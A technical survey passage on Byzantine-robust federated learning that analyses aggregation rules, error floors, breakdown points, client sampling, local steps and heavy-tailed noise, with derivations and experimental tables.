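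A simplified version of their construction, applied to the running example, shows why. Four clients have the loss (x − z)²/2, twelve have a constant loss, and the last four have x²/2. The server cannot distinguish between two cases.

- **Case A.** The last four clients are Byzantine. The honest average is (x − z)²/8 plus a constant, with its minimum at z.
- **Case B.** The first four clients are Byzantine. The honest average is x²/8 plus a constant, with its minimum at 0.

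In both cases, 4 of the 16 honest gradients equal some number u and the other 12 are zero. Their average is u/4 and their variance is 3u²/16, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 3. Whatever x the server chooses, it is at least |z|/2 away from one of the two minima, and in that case the squared gradient at x is at least z²/64. Since z can be any number, the error has no upper bound. Although 16 of the 20 clients are honest, 12 of them have zero gradients whatever the model, so there are only as many informative clients as attackers, four of each.

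Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues prove that every algorithm has problems on which its squared gradient is at least

(1/4) × fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

They also prove an upper bound for training with exact gradients and step size 1/L:

average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(F(x_0) − F_min)/((1 − κB²)T).

With the minimum κ, this floor is exactly four times the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that coefficient, so they concluded that known rules reach the optimal order of error but stop working before the breakdown point. The previous section showed that the trimmed mean has the minimum coefficient, so it works all the way up to the breakdown point. In the running example, its floor is at most G²/(3 − B²), and no algorithm can guarantee less than a quarter of that. It remains open whether training under attack must also be slower by the factor 1 − κB².

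Allouah and colleagues compare the breakdown point with an experiment on handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. The breakdown point would be a quarter if B² = 2, but they could only estimate G and B with a heuristic. The experiment also tested only these four combinations against one attack, so it cannot show that every algorithm would fail at that share.

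### Lower bounds for all algorithms and for particular rules

A floor exists even without differences in curvature. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their bucketing paper that for B = 0 every algorithm has an error of order (f/n)G² on some problem, however long it runs. This is again because honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers. In the running example, suppose 16 clients have the loss x²/2 and four have (x − z)²/2. If those four are Byzantine, the minimum is at 0. If instead four of the other 16 are Byzantine, the minimum is at z/4 and G² = 3z²/16. Any output is at least |z|/8 from one of these minima, so in that case the squared gradient at the output is at least G²/12.

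In the "mimic" attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, Byzantine clients exploit non-IID data by all copying one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and handwritten digits divided unevenly, accuracy was 93% for plain averaging, 92% for centred clipping, 79% for the geometric median, 64% for the coordinate-wise median and 37% for Krum. With IID data, all five methods stayed above 90%.

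The floor disappears if G = 0, which means all honest gradients vanish wherever the average gradient does. This can happen when a model is large enough to fit every client's data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with momentum then converges without a floor if B² is small enough. For a rule with coefficient κ, their condition amounts to κB² < 1/30. The argument above relaxes this to κB² < 0.9, and to any bound below 1 with a larger α.

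Ruan and colleagues prove a different kind of lower bound. They fix κ and look for the worst rule that satisfies the definition. Their example has two honest clients, no attackers and a rule designed to err in a harmful direction. The losses in the preprint give a bound that stays below about 7κG² as κB² approaches 1, so they do not establish the factor 1/(1 − κB²). A different choice of losses does. Let the two gradients be

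g_1 = x + (ax + b) and g_2 = x − (ax + b), with a = √κ B² and b = G√(1 − κB²).

The average is x, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the variance (ax + b)² is at most G² + B²x². The rule returns ḡ − √κ(g_1 − g_2)/2, so its squared error is always exactly κ times the variance. The update is zero at x = √κ G/√(1 − κB²), where the squared gradient is

κG²/(1 − κB²).

This equals the upper bound, so no proof can establish a lower floor using only the inequality between the rule's error and the honest variance. Ruan and colleagues use a similar rule to show that a floor of order κσ² is unavoidable without momentum. Neither example involves Krum or a median, and with no attackers, a server could avoid the error by using plain averaging.

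For Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean, the worst-case floor is exactly κ*G² when B = 0 and gradients are exact, where κ* is the rule's exact robustness coefficient. Adding the same vector to every input of such a rule R adds that vector to the output. Let y_1, …, y_n be the inputs on which R does worst, and let each honest client i have the loss ‖x + y_i‖²/2, whose gradient is x + y_i. If each Byzantine client j sends x + y_j, the rule returns x + R(y_1, …, y_n). Training therefore stops at x = −R(y_1, …, y_n), where the squared norm of the honest clients' average gradient is κ*G². In the running example, the floor is G²/3 for the trimmed mean, 1.29G² for the coordinate-wise median and between 1.29G² and 8G² for Krum.

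An error floor can remain even when no client attacks. Ruan and colleagues cite a result of Yang and colleagues that the squared distance between a robust rule's output and the average of all n clients' vectors can be at least f/(n − f) times the variance of those vectors. Suppose all 20 clients are honest, 16 with loss x²/2 and four with (x − 1)²/2. A robust rule that allows for four attackers must return the gradient on which the 16 clients agree, so training stops at x = 0. The average loss has its minimum at x = 0.2, and its squared gradient at x = 0 is 0.04, or G²/4.

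### What the experiments can confirm

Ruan and colleagues first tested their bounds on a one-dimensional problem with 20 honest clients, where the variance equals G² + B²‖∇F‖² exactly and an artificial rule always errs by the maximum κ allows. The final error grew with both κ and B². They built the problem to satisfy the theory, so this result checks the algebra more than the assumptions. Their formulas also require B² to be below 7/3, so κB² stays below 0.47 even at their largest κ, 0.2. The experiment does not test what happens near κB² = 1.

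They then trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 clients, using Krum or MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and the two medians. They divided the images among the clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A parameter of 0.1 gives clients very different mixtures of digits, while 10 gives them similar ones. The baseline averaged only the honest clients' updates and used momentum.

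| Data | Batch size | Byzantine clients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 64 | 0 | Momentum made almost no difference; both versions were worse than the baseline |
| Similar | 1 | 0 | Much worse than the baseline without momentum, about equal with it |
| Very different | 1 | 0 or 4 | Momentum helped, but a gap remained |

The four attackers flipped labels, reversed the sign of their gradients or made small shifts designed to avoid detection. Results were similar for a larger network on CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 4 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. In both cases, momentum largely offset the damage from noise but not the damage from differences between clients' data, as the theory predicts.

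The experiments cannot confirm the size of the floor or the condition κB² < 1, because Ruan and colleagues did not measure G, B or σ for these networks. They reported loss and accuracy, while the non-convex theorems bound the gradient. Training stopped after 15,000 to 50,000 rounds, so part of the remaining gap could be slow convergence instead of a permanent floor. In the digit experiments, they fixed α at 0.1, but the theorem needs α to shrink with the step size.

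The bounds also assume the worst attack, and under milder ones a robust rule can perform worse than plain averaging. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that follow the protocol but have false labels, in networks without a central server. In one test, ten clients each held data for a different digit, and one had flipped labels. A plain weighted average was clearly more accurate than five robust rules in one of the two network layouts.

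To make the same comparison with a server, suppose the Byzantine gradients are always within a distance A of the true average gradient. Plain averaging then has a squared error of at most (f/n)²A², or 0.04A² in the running example, while the trimmed mean's worst case is G²/3 for B = 0. Averaging therefore has the better guarantee if A² is less than about 8G². According to Peng and colleagues, A is of the same order as the differences between honest clients when their data are very different.

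### Heterogeneity along the training path

The definition of (G, B)-dissimilarity covers every x, but the proofs use it only at the points that training visits. For exact gradients, the descent inequality gives

average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2(F(x_0) − F_min)/(γT) + κ × average of V_t,

where V_t is the variance of the honest gradients in round t. Constants that hold everywhere are therefore sufficient but may greatly overstate the floor.

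In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculate the variance along the path instead of assuming a bound. In their linear model, each honest client i has its own true parameters θ_i, and its outputs are θ_i times the input plus noise. Each honest client computes a gradient on τ fresh examples in every round. They assume every client's inputs have the identity matrix as their second-moment matrix, so client i's expected gradient at x is 2(x − θ_i). The difference between two clients' expected gradients therefore doesn't depend on x, which gives B = 0.

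With finite batches, a term proportional to the gradient returns. The second-moment matrix of a batch differs from the identity by an amount of order 1/√τ, and this deviation multiplies the distance from x to the true parameters. Toso and colleagues show that, with high probability and up to constants, the variance averaged over the rounds is at most

(average of ‖θ_i − θ_j‖² over pairs of honest clients) + (label noise)/τ + B² × average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖²,

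where B² is of order 1/τ, up to logarithmic factors. The condition on κB² thus becomes a minimum batch size, which any fixed κ can meet. Larger batches also reduce the part of the floor that comes from label noise. The part that comes from differences between the θ_i remains, multiplied by κ.

This is consistent with the breakdown point because the assumption of identical second moments excludes the differences in curvature that make B large. In the two-client example from Allouah and colleagues, the inputs are 1 and 0, so the second moments are also 1 and 0, and no batch size makes them equal. Toso and colleagues note that rescaling the inputs can satisfy the assumption if their second-moment matrix is known and invertible. But if each client rescales its inputs differently, its true parameters change too. Two clients whose parameters agreed before the rescaling may disagree afterwards,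 so the difference between them contributes to G instead of B.

Toso and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear models under further conditions, including the PL condition and the same input distribution for all clients. The minimum batch size then grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, each client could need on the order of a million new examples in every round, depending on the constants. Many federated clients have only a small, fixed set of data. Toso and colleagues leave that case to future work.

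## Proofs for local training, sampled clients and an unknown number of attackers

The proofs so far assume that every client reports in every round, that it sends one gradient or a running average of gradients, and that the server knows f, the number of malicious clients. In federated averaging, the standard training method, the server instead draws a random subset of clients without knowing how many of them are malicious, and each client takes several training steps on its own data.

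### Local steps and client drift

Suppose each client starts from the server's model x, takes H gradient steps of size γ_c and sends the resulting change in its model. Dividing this change by −Hγ_c gives the average of H gradients, but the client computed only the first of them at x and the rest at its own local model. Noise and differences in the clients' data make the local models move apart during a round, which is called client drift.

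Drift can shift the final model even without attackers. Suppose one client has the loss x²/2 and another has the loss 5(x − 1)², so the average loss is smallest at x = 0.91. With ten local steps of size 0.1, the second client reaches its own minimum in one step and stays there, while the first has not reached its minimum after all ten. Plain averaging then converges to x = 0.61, where the average gradient is −1.67. With local steps of size 0.01, the average gradient at the point of convergence is −0.20, and with steps of size 0.001 it is −0.019.

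With a robust rule, drift also increases the variance that κ multiplies. Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, bound this effect. They assume that every client's true gradient, not just the average one, lies within G of ∇F(x). If γ_c is at most 1/(8HL), the squared distance between two honest local models, averaged over a round, is at most

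7H²γ_c²(σ² + 3G²).

L-smoothness bounds the difference between gradients in terms of this distance. At the largest permitted step size, drift adds at most 0.11σ² + 0.33G² to the squared difference, however many local steps the clients take.

Their server combines the updates with a filter from high-dimensional statistics. It gives all updates equal weight, finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores each update by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. It then lowers each weight in proportion to the update's score, reducing the weight of the highest-scoring update to zero. The server repeats the scoring and reweighting until the largest variance in any direction falls below a threshold, then returns the weighted mean. The filter works because attackers cannot move the mean far without creating variance. If a share δ of the clients moves the mean by s, the variance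 in the direction of the shift is at least s²(1 − δ)/δ, or 4s² for δ = 0.2. However, the server needs to know σ and G to set the threshold.

In the preprint, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020), Data and Diggavi allowed just under a quarter of the reporting clients to be Byzantine. The published version uses a different filter and raises the limit to just under a third. For a non-convex loss and T local steps in total, it guarantees

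average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 16HL(F(x_0) − F_min)/T + (9/2)(3E_f/H + 11Hσ² + 36HG²),

where E_f bounds the filter's squared error and grows like H². Every part of the floor therefore grows in proportion to H. The floor does not vanish without attackers either: with exact gradients it is still at least 162HG². Local steps do not reduce the number of rounds in this bound, because T/H is the number of rounds and the step size shrinks as H grows.

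The noise part of E_f also contains a factor 1 + 3d/(2n̂), where d is the number of parameters and n̂ the number of reporting clients. Data and Diggavi chose the filter because the error of medians and trimmed means can grow with √d when one measures the honest clients' spread in the direction where it is largest. But their proof bounds the noise in that direction by the total noise over all coordinates, then multiplies by this factor. For the network in their experiments, with 19,885 parameters and 200 clients, the factor is about 150. The error bound for an (f, κ)-robust rule has no such factor. In the experiments, with 25 attackers and seven local steps, the filter consistently beat Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

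The guarantee also needs very many clients. It can fail with a probability of up to

(T/H) × exp(−ε²(1 − δ)n̂/16),

where ε is the gap between δ and one third. With 20% attackers, keeping this below 1% over 1,000 rounds takes about 13,000 reporting clients. If clients compute exact gradients, this failure probability disappears.

### When a round draws too many attackers

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server draws 10 at random in each round. It expects two attackers, but the number varies:

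| Attackers among the 10 | Chance in one round | Chance at least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 11% | Almost certain |
| 5 or more | 2.5% | Almost certain |
| 6 or more (a majority) | 0.39% | 98% |

Four attackers exceed the one-third limit, and five leave no honest majority, which every robust rule needs. A single bad round can undo all earlier progress, because the attackers can then move the model anywhere.

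Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sample size that makes such rounds unlikely. Let the server draw n̂ clients and use a rule that tolerates f̂ attackers among them, with f/n < f̂/n̂ < 1/2. The chance that one draw contains more than f̂ attackers is at most exp(−n̂D), where

D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), with a = f̂/n̂ and b = f/n.

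D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tolerated share a is from the true share b. Adding up the chances over T rounds shows that the limit holds throughout training with probability at least 1 − q if

**n̂ ≥ ln(T/q)/D.**

A suitable f̂ exists whenever n̂ is at least ln(4T/q)/D + 3, with D computed at a = 1/2, or when all n clients are drawn. For 20% attackers, 1,000 rounds and q = 1%, rounding gives 60 clients. The formula does not depend on the total number of clients, and a million rounds would need only 91.

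In a small population the condition is stricter than necessary. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers, drawing 27 clients keeps the risk below 1% by exact calculation, and drawing 41 makes a Byzantine majority impossible. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients, about half the 57 the formula requires.

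A sample that barely meets the condition gives a poor guarantee, because the rule has to tolerate almost half of the sample being attackers. The table shows this for a large population with 20% attackers, again for 1,000 rounds and q = 1%. The last column is the smallest κ that any rule can have, f̂/(n̂ − 2f̂).

| Clients per round | Attackers the rule must tolerate | Smallest κ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 29 | 14.5 |
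| 100 | 42 | 2.6 |
| 196 | 69 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 263 | 0.55 |

If all clients took part, the smallest κ would be 0.33. According to Allouah and colleagues, returns diminish beyond a second threshold, here 196 clients, because the error floor already has the best possible order. Going from 196 to 1,000 clients still improves the constant, since it halves κ.

### A theorem for sampling and local steps together

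Their convergence theorem covers federated averaging with any (f̂, κ)-robust rule in place of the average. It assumes that every honest client's loss is L-smooth and that B = 0. With step sizes chosen for T rounds, and with probability at least 1 − q,

average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ O(√((σ²/H + rG²)/(n̂T)) + T^(−2/3) + 1/T) + O(κ(σ²/H + G²)),

where the starting loss and L count as constants. The number r = 1 − (n̂ − f̂)/(n − f) reflects the honest clients that the server leaves out of a round. If it draws everyone, r is zero. Otherwise, the choice of clients adds noise that depends on how much their data differ.

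Drift appears only in the T^(−2/3) term, which vanishes when H = 1. It fades because the local step size shrinks as training gets longer, as in the two-client example. The floor contains σ²/H instead of σ², since each honest update averages H noisy gradients. More local steps therefore lower the floor, whereas they raise it in the bound of Data and Diggavi. That increase appears to come from their proof, because the newer theorem has no such factor even at a fixed step size of 1/(36HL). In experiments with 5 to 35 local steps, more steps improved accuracy under the stronger attacks, which agrees with the newer theorem.

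The full floor, 165κ(σ²/H + 6G²), has large constants. For H = 1 and B = 0, the floor for plain gradients with all clients present was κ(σ² + G²). Like client momentum, local steps do not remove the G² term.

### Momentum that goes stale

Client momentum would remove the remaining noise, but Allouah and colleagues consider it impractical when clients are sampled. If the server draws each client with probability p, a momentum with weight α on the newest gradient averages gradients from about the last 1/(αp) rounds. For α = 0.01 and p = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds, compared with 100 if every client took part in every round. With 1,000 clients drawn from a million, each client takes part only about once in 1,000 rounds, so it has hardly any gradients to average. Allouah and colleagues left open whether any method could close the gap.

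Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, propose that the server store the latest momentum of every client. In each round, it applies the robust rule to all n stored vectors, including those of clients it did not draw. The Byzantine share is then always f/n, even if every client in the round is an attacker. Their algorithm, DeMoA, updates the stored vectors by

m_i ← (1 − αp)m_i + αg_i if the server draws client i,

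m_i ← (1 − αp)m_i otherwise.

A simpler method would use (1 − α)m_i + αg_i for the clients it draws and leave the other vectors unchanged. Both have the same expected update, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that the simpler one has more variance, by an extra term α²p(1 − p)‖m_i‖². Their calculation leaves out a cross term. For an exact gradient, the variances are

- DeMoA: α²p(1 − p)‖∇F_i(x)‖²;
- the simpler method: α²p(1 − p)‖∇F_i(x) − m_i‖².

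The simpler method therefore has less variance whenever the stored momentum is close to the current gradient. If a client's gradient never changes, its momentum under the simpler method settles at exactly that gradient, while its momentum under DeMoA keeps fluctuating. DeMoA's fixed coefficient makes the recursion easier to analyse, and the convergence proof does not depend on this comparison.

For a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator and δ = f/n, the theorem gives an error floor of order cδG². The floor contains neither σ² nor a factor 1/p, so sampling doesn't raise it. In DeMoA, sampling only slows training, because the leading terms shrink like 1/√(pT). With p = 0.1, reaching the same bound takes about ten times as many rounds, but no more gradients in total. Like DeMoA, an earlier method by Malinovsky and colleagues, which clips differences between gradients, tolerates rounds with a Byzantine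 majority. But according to Allouah and colleagues, it needs occasional rounds with all clients, and its error floor is inversely proportional to how often these occur.

The proof requires

δ < 1/(60c(B² + α(1 − p))).

The term α(1 − p) comes from the fluctuation just described. For c = 10, B = 0, α = 1 and a very small p, the condition allows fewer than one client in 600 to be Byzantine. Longer training relaxes the condition, because α shrinks with the step size. For α = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the limit is about 18% of clients.

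DeMoA also requires all clients to take part in the first round. Each client computes only one gradient per round, so the theorem does not cover local training. The server must store one vector per client, which means 10¹² numbers for a million clients and a million parameters.

Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and p = 0.1. Two methods that aggregated only the sampled clients' updates had a Byzantine majority among those clients in the first epoch and collapsed. DeMoA with centred clipping reached the highest accuracy in most settings, although DeMoA performed poorly with some other aggregation rules.

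Xu and colleagues' server momentum avoids stale vectors because clients store nothing between rounds. But it still has an error floor, and the theorem assumes that every client reports in each round.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean require a parameter f̂, the number of attackers they tolerate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* analyses what happens when f̂ differs from the true number f.

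Training can diverge if the server guesses too few attackers. If it trims three values at each end but four attackers send enormous numbers, one of those numbers enters the average of the remaining 14 values, and the attackers can move the output as far as they like. The paper proves that for every guess f̂ below the true number f, there are an (f̂, κ)-robust rule and smooth losses for which training diverges from any starting point and with any constant step size.

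Guessing too high is safe but costly. A rule that tolerates f̂ attackers keeps its κ when there are fewer, but for f ≤ f̂ its coefficient cannot be lower than

**κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).**

This follows from the earlier example of zeros and ones if the f̂ clients that send 1 are all honest. For n = 20 and f = 4, the limit is 0.33 for f̂ = 4, 0.6 for f̂ = 6 and 1.29 for f̂ = 9.

The paper shows that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. The trimmed mean reaches it exactly. The earlier argument for f̂ = f still applies, except that the server also discards the f̂ − f smallest honest numbers, which can only raise the output that the attackers are trying to lower. The coordinate-wise median of 20 values is the trimmed mean with f̂ = 9, so it always has the disadvantage of the most cautious guess.

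The same ratio applies to training. The paper proves that, for B = 0, exact gradients and any number of local steps, the error on some problem is at least f̂G²/(n − f − f̂) unless the model never moves. It also proves an upper bound of 90κG² plus a term that shrinks like T^(−2/3). The error caused by caution is therefore proportional to G².

An experiment on CIFAR-10 shows both effects. It used 16 clients, the trimmed mean and many local steps per round, with attackers sending random noise. The table gives accuracy when the clients' data differed strongly (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and when it was similar (parameter 10).

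| f̂ | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined training, even though the attack was crude. Overestimating it by three lowered performance by 11 percentage points when the clients' data differed and by about 2 when the data were similar.

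When clients are sampled, the server must overestimate the number of attackers in most rounds, because f̂ has to cover the worst draw. The formula for overestimation shows that this does less harm than the table of sample sizes suggests. With 60 clients per round and f̂ = 29, the smallest possible κ of 14.5 applies only to a round with 29 attackers. In a typical round with 12 attackers, the trimmed mean's coefficient is 29/(60 − 12 − 29), or about 1.5. The theorem of Allouah and colleagues uses the worst-case coefficient in every round, so a proof that used the actual number of attackers in each round could guarantee a much lower error floor.

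## Proofs under weaker noise and smoothness assumptions

The proofs for sampled clients and local training still assume that one constant L bounds the curvature of the loss everywhere, that gradient noise has finite variance, and that Euclidean distance is the right measure of error. Neural network training may violate all three. Several papers from 2026 drop one of these assumptions but often make a stronger assumption elsewhere.

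### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The loss x⁴ has curvature 12x², so no constant L bounds it. A gradient step of size γ turns x into x(1 − 4γx²), which is farther from the minimum than x whenever 4γx² is above 2. With γ = 0.1, training from x = 2 converges, but training from x = 3 jumps to −7.8 and then to 182. Every fixed step size fails this way if training starts far enough from the minimum. The proof could instead use the largest curvature in a bounded region, but it would then have to show that training stays in that region under attack. The 2017 theorem needs an extra assumption about the shape of the loss to guarantee this.

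(L₀, L₁)-smoothness lets the curvature grow with the gradient. For twice differentiable losses, it requires the curvature at x to be at most L₀ + L₁‖∇F(x)‖ in every direction. The loss x⁴ satisfies this with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* cites measurements on deep networks in which curvature grew roughly linearly with the gradient norm during training.

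The paper's algorithm, Byz-NSGDM, controls the length of each step. Clients send momentum, the server applies a robust rule to get R, and the model moves a distance of exactly γ:

x_next = x − γR/‖R‖.

With e = R − ∇F(x), the triangle and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities show that the component of ∇F(x) along R is at least ‖∇F(x)‖ − 2‖e‖. The descent inequality becomes

F(x_next) ≤ F(x) − γ‖∇F(x)‖ + 2γ‖e‖ + (γ²/2) exp(γL₁) (L₀ + L₁ × average of ‖∇F_i(x)‖).

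The last term still grows with the gradients, but it is multiplied by γ². If γ is small compared with 1/L₁, the guaranteed decrease γ‖∇F(x)‖ exceeds the part of that term that grows with ‖∇F(x)‖, however large the gradient is.

Because the error appears unsquared, the paper also removes the squares from the definition of robustness. It requires

‖R − x̄_S‖ ≤ κ₁ × (average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖ over S).

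For B = 0, step sizes proportional to T^(−3/4) and a momentum weight of about T^(−1/2), the theorem states that

**smallest E‖∇F(x_t)‖ over T rounds ≤ O(T^(−1/4)) + 4κ₁G.**

The first term shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary SGD. The step size depends on L₁ and κ₁, but the server can set it without L₀ or the noise level.

Removing the squares makes the theorem's floor higher than it has to be when attackers are rare. Suppose a small share δ of the honest vectors equals 1 and the rest equal 0. Their average is δ, and their average distance from it is about 2δ. A robust rule may have to return 0, which is an error of δ, so κ₁ is at least about 1/2 even with a single attacker among a million clients, and the floor is at least 2G. With squares, the squared error is δ² and the variance is about δ, so κ can shrink with δ.

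A small change to the proof, which the paper does not make, lets it use squared distances again. The triangle inequality also holds for the root mean square distance √V, so one can bound √V by a sum of three terms, which come from the differences between true gradients, the staleness of the momentum and the noise. The last two terms vanish as training gets longer, which leaves a floor of 2√κ G. This floor is 1.15G for the trimmed mean in the running example, whereas 4κ₁G is at least 2.67G for any rule.

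The condition B = 0 is a more serious limitation. The theorem allows losses that grow quickly, but this condition requires the honest clients' gradients to stay within a bounded distance of each other. Two honest clients with losses x⁴ and 2x⁴ violate it because their gradients differ by 4x³, which exceeds any constant G for large enough x.

In the paper's experiments, 3 of 20 clients were Byzantine. On the loss ‖x‖⁴ in ten dimensions, Byz-NSGDM reached gradient norms of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for momentum with a constant step size. The experimenters tuned the constant step size for this starting point, so it did not diverge. The differences between clients correspond to G of about 0.1, which puts the theorem's floor at 0.24 or more. This is tens of thousands of times higher than the measured gradients, so these attacks were evidently far from the worst case. On handwritten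 digits, when attackers reversed their gradients, accuracy was 86% with normalization and at most 82% without it. Normalization made little difference under two other attacks.

### From expected results to single runs

Most of the theorems so far bound an expectation, which is an average over possible training runs. *Fixing by Mixing* notes this limitation in its theorem for noisy gradients. An engineer who trains a large model only once needs a guarantee for that run. Markov's inequality gives such a guarantee, but to cover 99.9% of runs it multiplies the whole bound by 1,000, including the error floor. A high-probability theorem typically replaces this factor with a power of log(1/q), where q is the allowed probability of failure. For q = 0.001, log(1/q) is about 7.

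Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, prove such a theorem for client momentum with any (f, κ)-robust rule. For B = 0, with probability at least 1 − q and up to logarithmic factors,

average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ O(1/√T) + O(κG²).

The floor has the same order as in the theorems about expectations. The proof relies on the worst-case form of (f, κ)-robustness, which holds for every draw, so it is enough to show that the honest vectors' variance is small with high probability. A guarantee that holds only on average over random shuffles, such as the one for bucketing, would not be enough.

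In exchange, the proof needs the stronger assumption that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that the expectation of exp(‖noise‖²/σ²) is at most e. The probability that the noise's norm exceeds 4σ is then at most 3 in 10 million. The density 3x⁻⁴ has finite variance but violates this condition.

Islamov and colleagues also cover differential privacy. Many earlier proofs that combined privacy with robustness assumed bounded gradients, which excludes even the loss x²/2. In the new algorithm, each client limits the length of the update it sends for a stored vector, so its message is bounded even when its gradient is not. The proof needs a bound on the distance between clients' gradients only at the starting point, where some bound always exists.

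The new bound is proportional to the starting loss, so it does not contradict the breakdown point, beyond which no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error. In the construction behind the breakdown point, the starting loss grows as fast as the unavoidable error.

The bound with privacy is also weak. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at least L(F(x_0) − F_min) times R + R^(2/3), where

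R = √d/(ε√(n − f)) + √κ √d/ε + √κ

and a smaller ε means more privacy. For a million parameters, 16 honest clients, ε = 10 and κ = 1/3, R is about 83. But L-smoothness already guarantees that the squared gradient at the starting point is at most 2L(F(x_0) − F_min). Unless the hidden constants are very small, the theorem does not show that training improves such a model. The last term, √κ, also remains when the data are IID, unlike the floor κG² in the theorem without privacy noise.

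### Noise with infinite variance

Papers use "heavy-tailed" for several different conditions, which *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) warns against merging under one label. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning at Edge* (Tao, Cui and colleagues, 2023), the term means that each coordinate of a gradient has a finite second moment, and therefore finite variance, but possibly no finite higher moments. Each client computes a robust average of its own examples, and the server takes the trimmed mean of the results. For a fixed number of parameters, the error has the same order in n, f/n and the number of examples per client as in Yin and colleagues' analysis, but without their assumption of sub-exponential tails.

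A weaker condition requires only that E‖noise‖^p ≤ σ^p for some p between 1 and 2. For example, a random number X with density 1.5x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1 has mean 3 but an infinite second moment, and E X^p is finite only for p below 1.5. *Decentralized SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Armacki, Cai and Sayed, 2026) reports that researchers first saw signs of such heavy-tailed noise while training the language model BERT.

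For such noise, the usual inequality E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κE[V] holds but gives no finite bound, because E[V] is infinite. Momentum does not help, since an average of finitely many gradients with infinite variance also has infinite variance. The difficulty arises because the proof compares R with the honest average ḡ, which one extreme gradient can badly distort. The rule's output can still have finite variance. Krum's does here, and as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, it has a lighter tail than a single honest gradient.

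**Clipping without attackers.** Clipping shortens every gradient longer than a threshold c to length c. This makes the variance finite but adds a bias. For the example above, the expected clipped value is 3 − 2/√c:

| Threshold c | Expected value (true mean 3) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.37 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 2.98 | 388 |
| No clipping | 3 | Infinite |

Armacki and colleagues prove that if each true gradient is no longer than c/2, the average of n independent clipped gradients has a variance of at most 18c^(2−p)σ^p/n. A threshold that grows with the planned number of rounds makes the bias vanish, while smaller steps control the growing variance. For L-smooth non-convex losses, the gradient norm then falls like

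(nT)^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)),

up to logarithmic factors, both in expectation and with high probability. This is the best possible order. For p = 2, halving the gradient norm takes 16 times as many rounds, and for p = 1.5 it takes 32 times as many. Their clients exchange models over a network, and a central server corresponds to a network in which every client is connected to every other.

Normalizing each client's gradient, instead of clipping it, can prevent convergence. If two clients have gradients x and x − 10, their normalized gradients cancel at every point between 0 and 10, so the model doesn't move. Byz-NSGDM avoids this problem because its server normalizes only after aggregation. *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (Liu and Zhou, 2025) shows that the optimal rate can be reached without clipping.

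**With attackers.** A Byzantine version does exist. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, combine clipping, client momentum, a robust rule and normalized steps. Clipping limits the spread of the honest vectors, so (f, κ)-robustness becomes useful again. For L-smooth non-convex losses and B = 0, they prove that with high probability

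average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖ ≤ O(√(f/n) G) + O(((1/n + √(f/n))/T)^((p−1)/(3p−2))),

up to logarithmic factors in the second term. This requires a rule whose κ is of order f/n, such as the trimmed mean or Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing. The floor has the best possible order. In the running example, 1/n + √(f/n) is 0.50, compared with 0.05 without attackers, so the second term takes about ten times as many rounds to reach the same value.

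Tao and colleagues make one strong assumption, which is that the p-th moment of the whole gradient, not only of its noise, is bounded by the same constant at every x. By Jensen's inequality, no honest client's true gradient can then exceed that constant. Their theorem restricts the noise much less than the theorem of Islamov and colleagues does, but it requires bounded gradients, which theirs does not.

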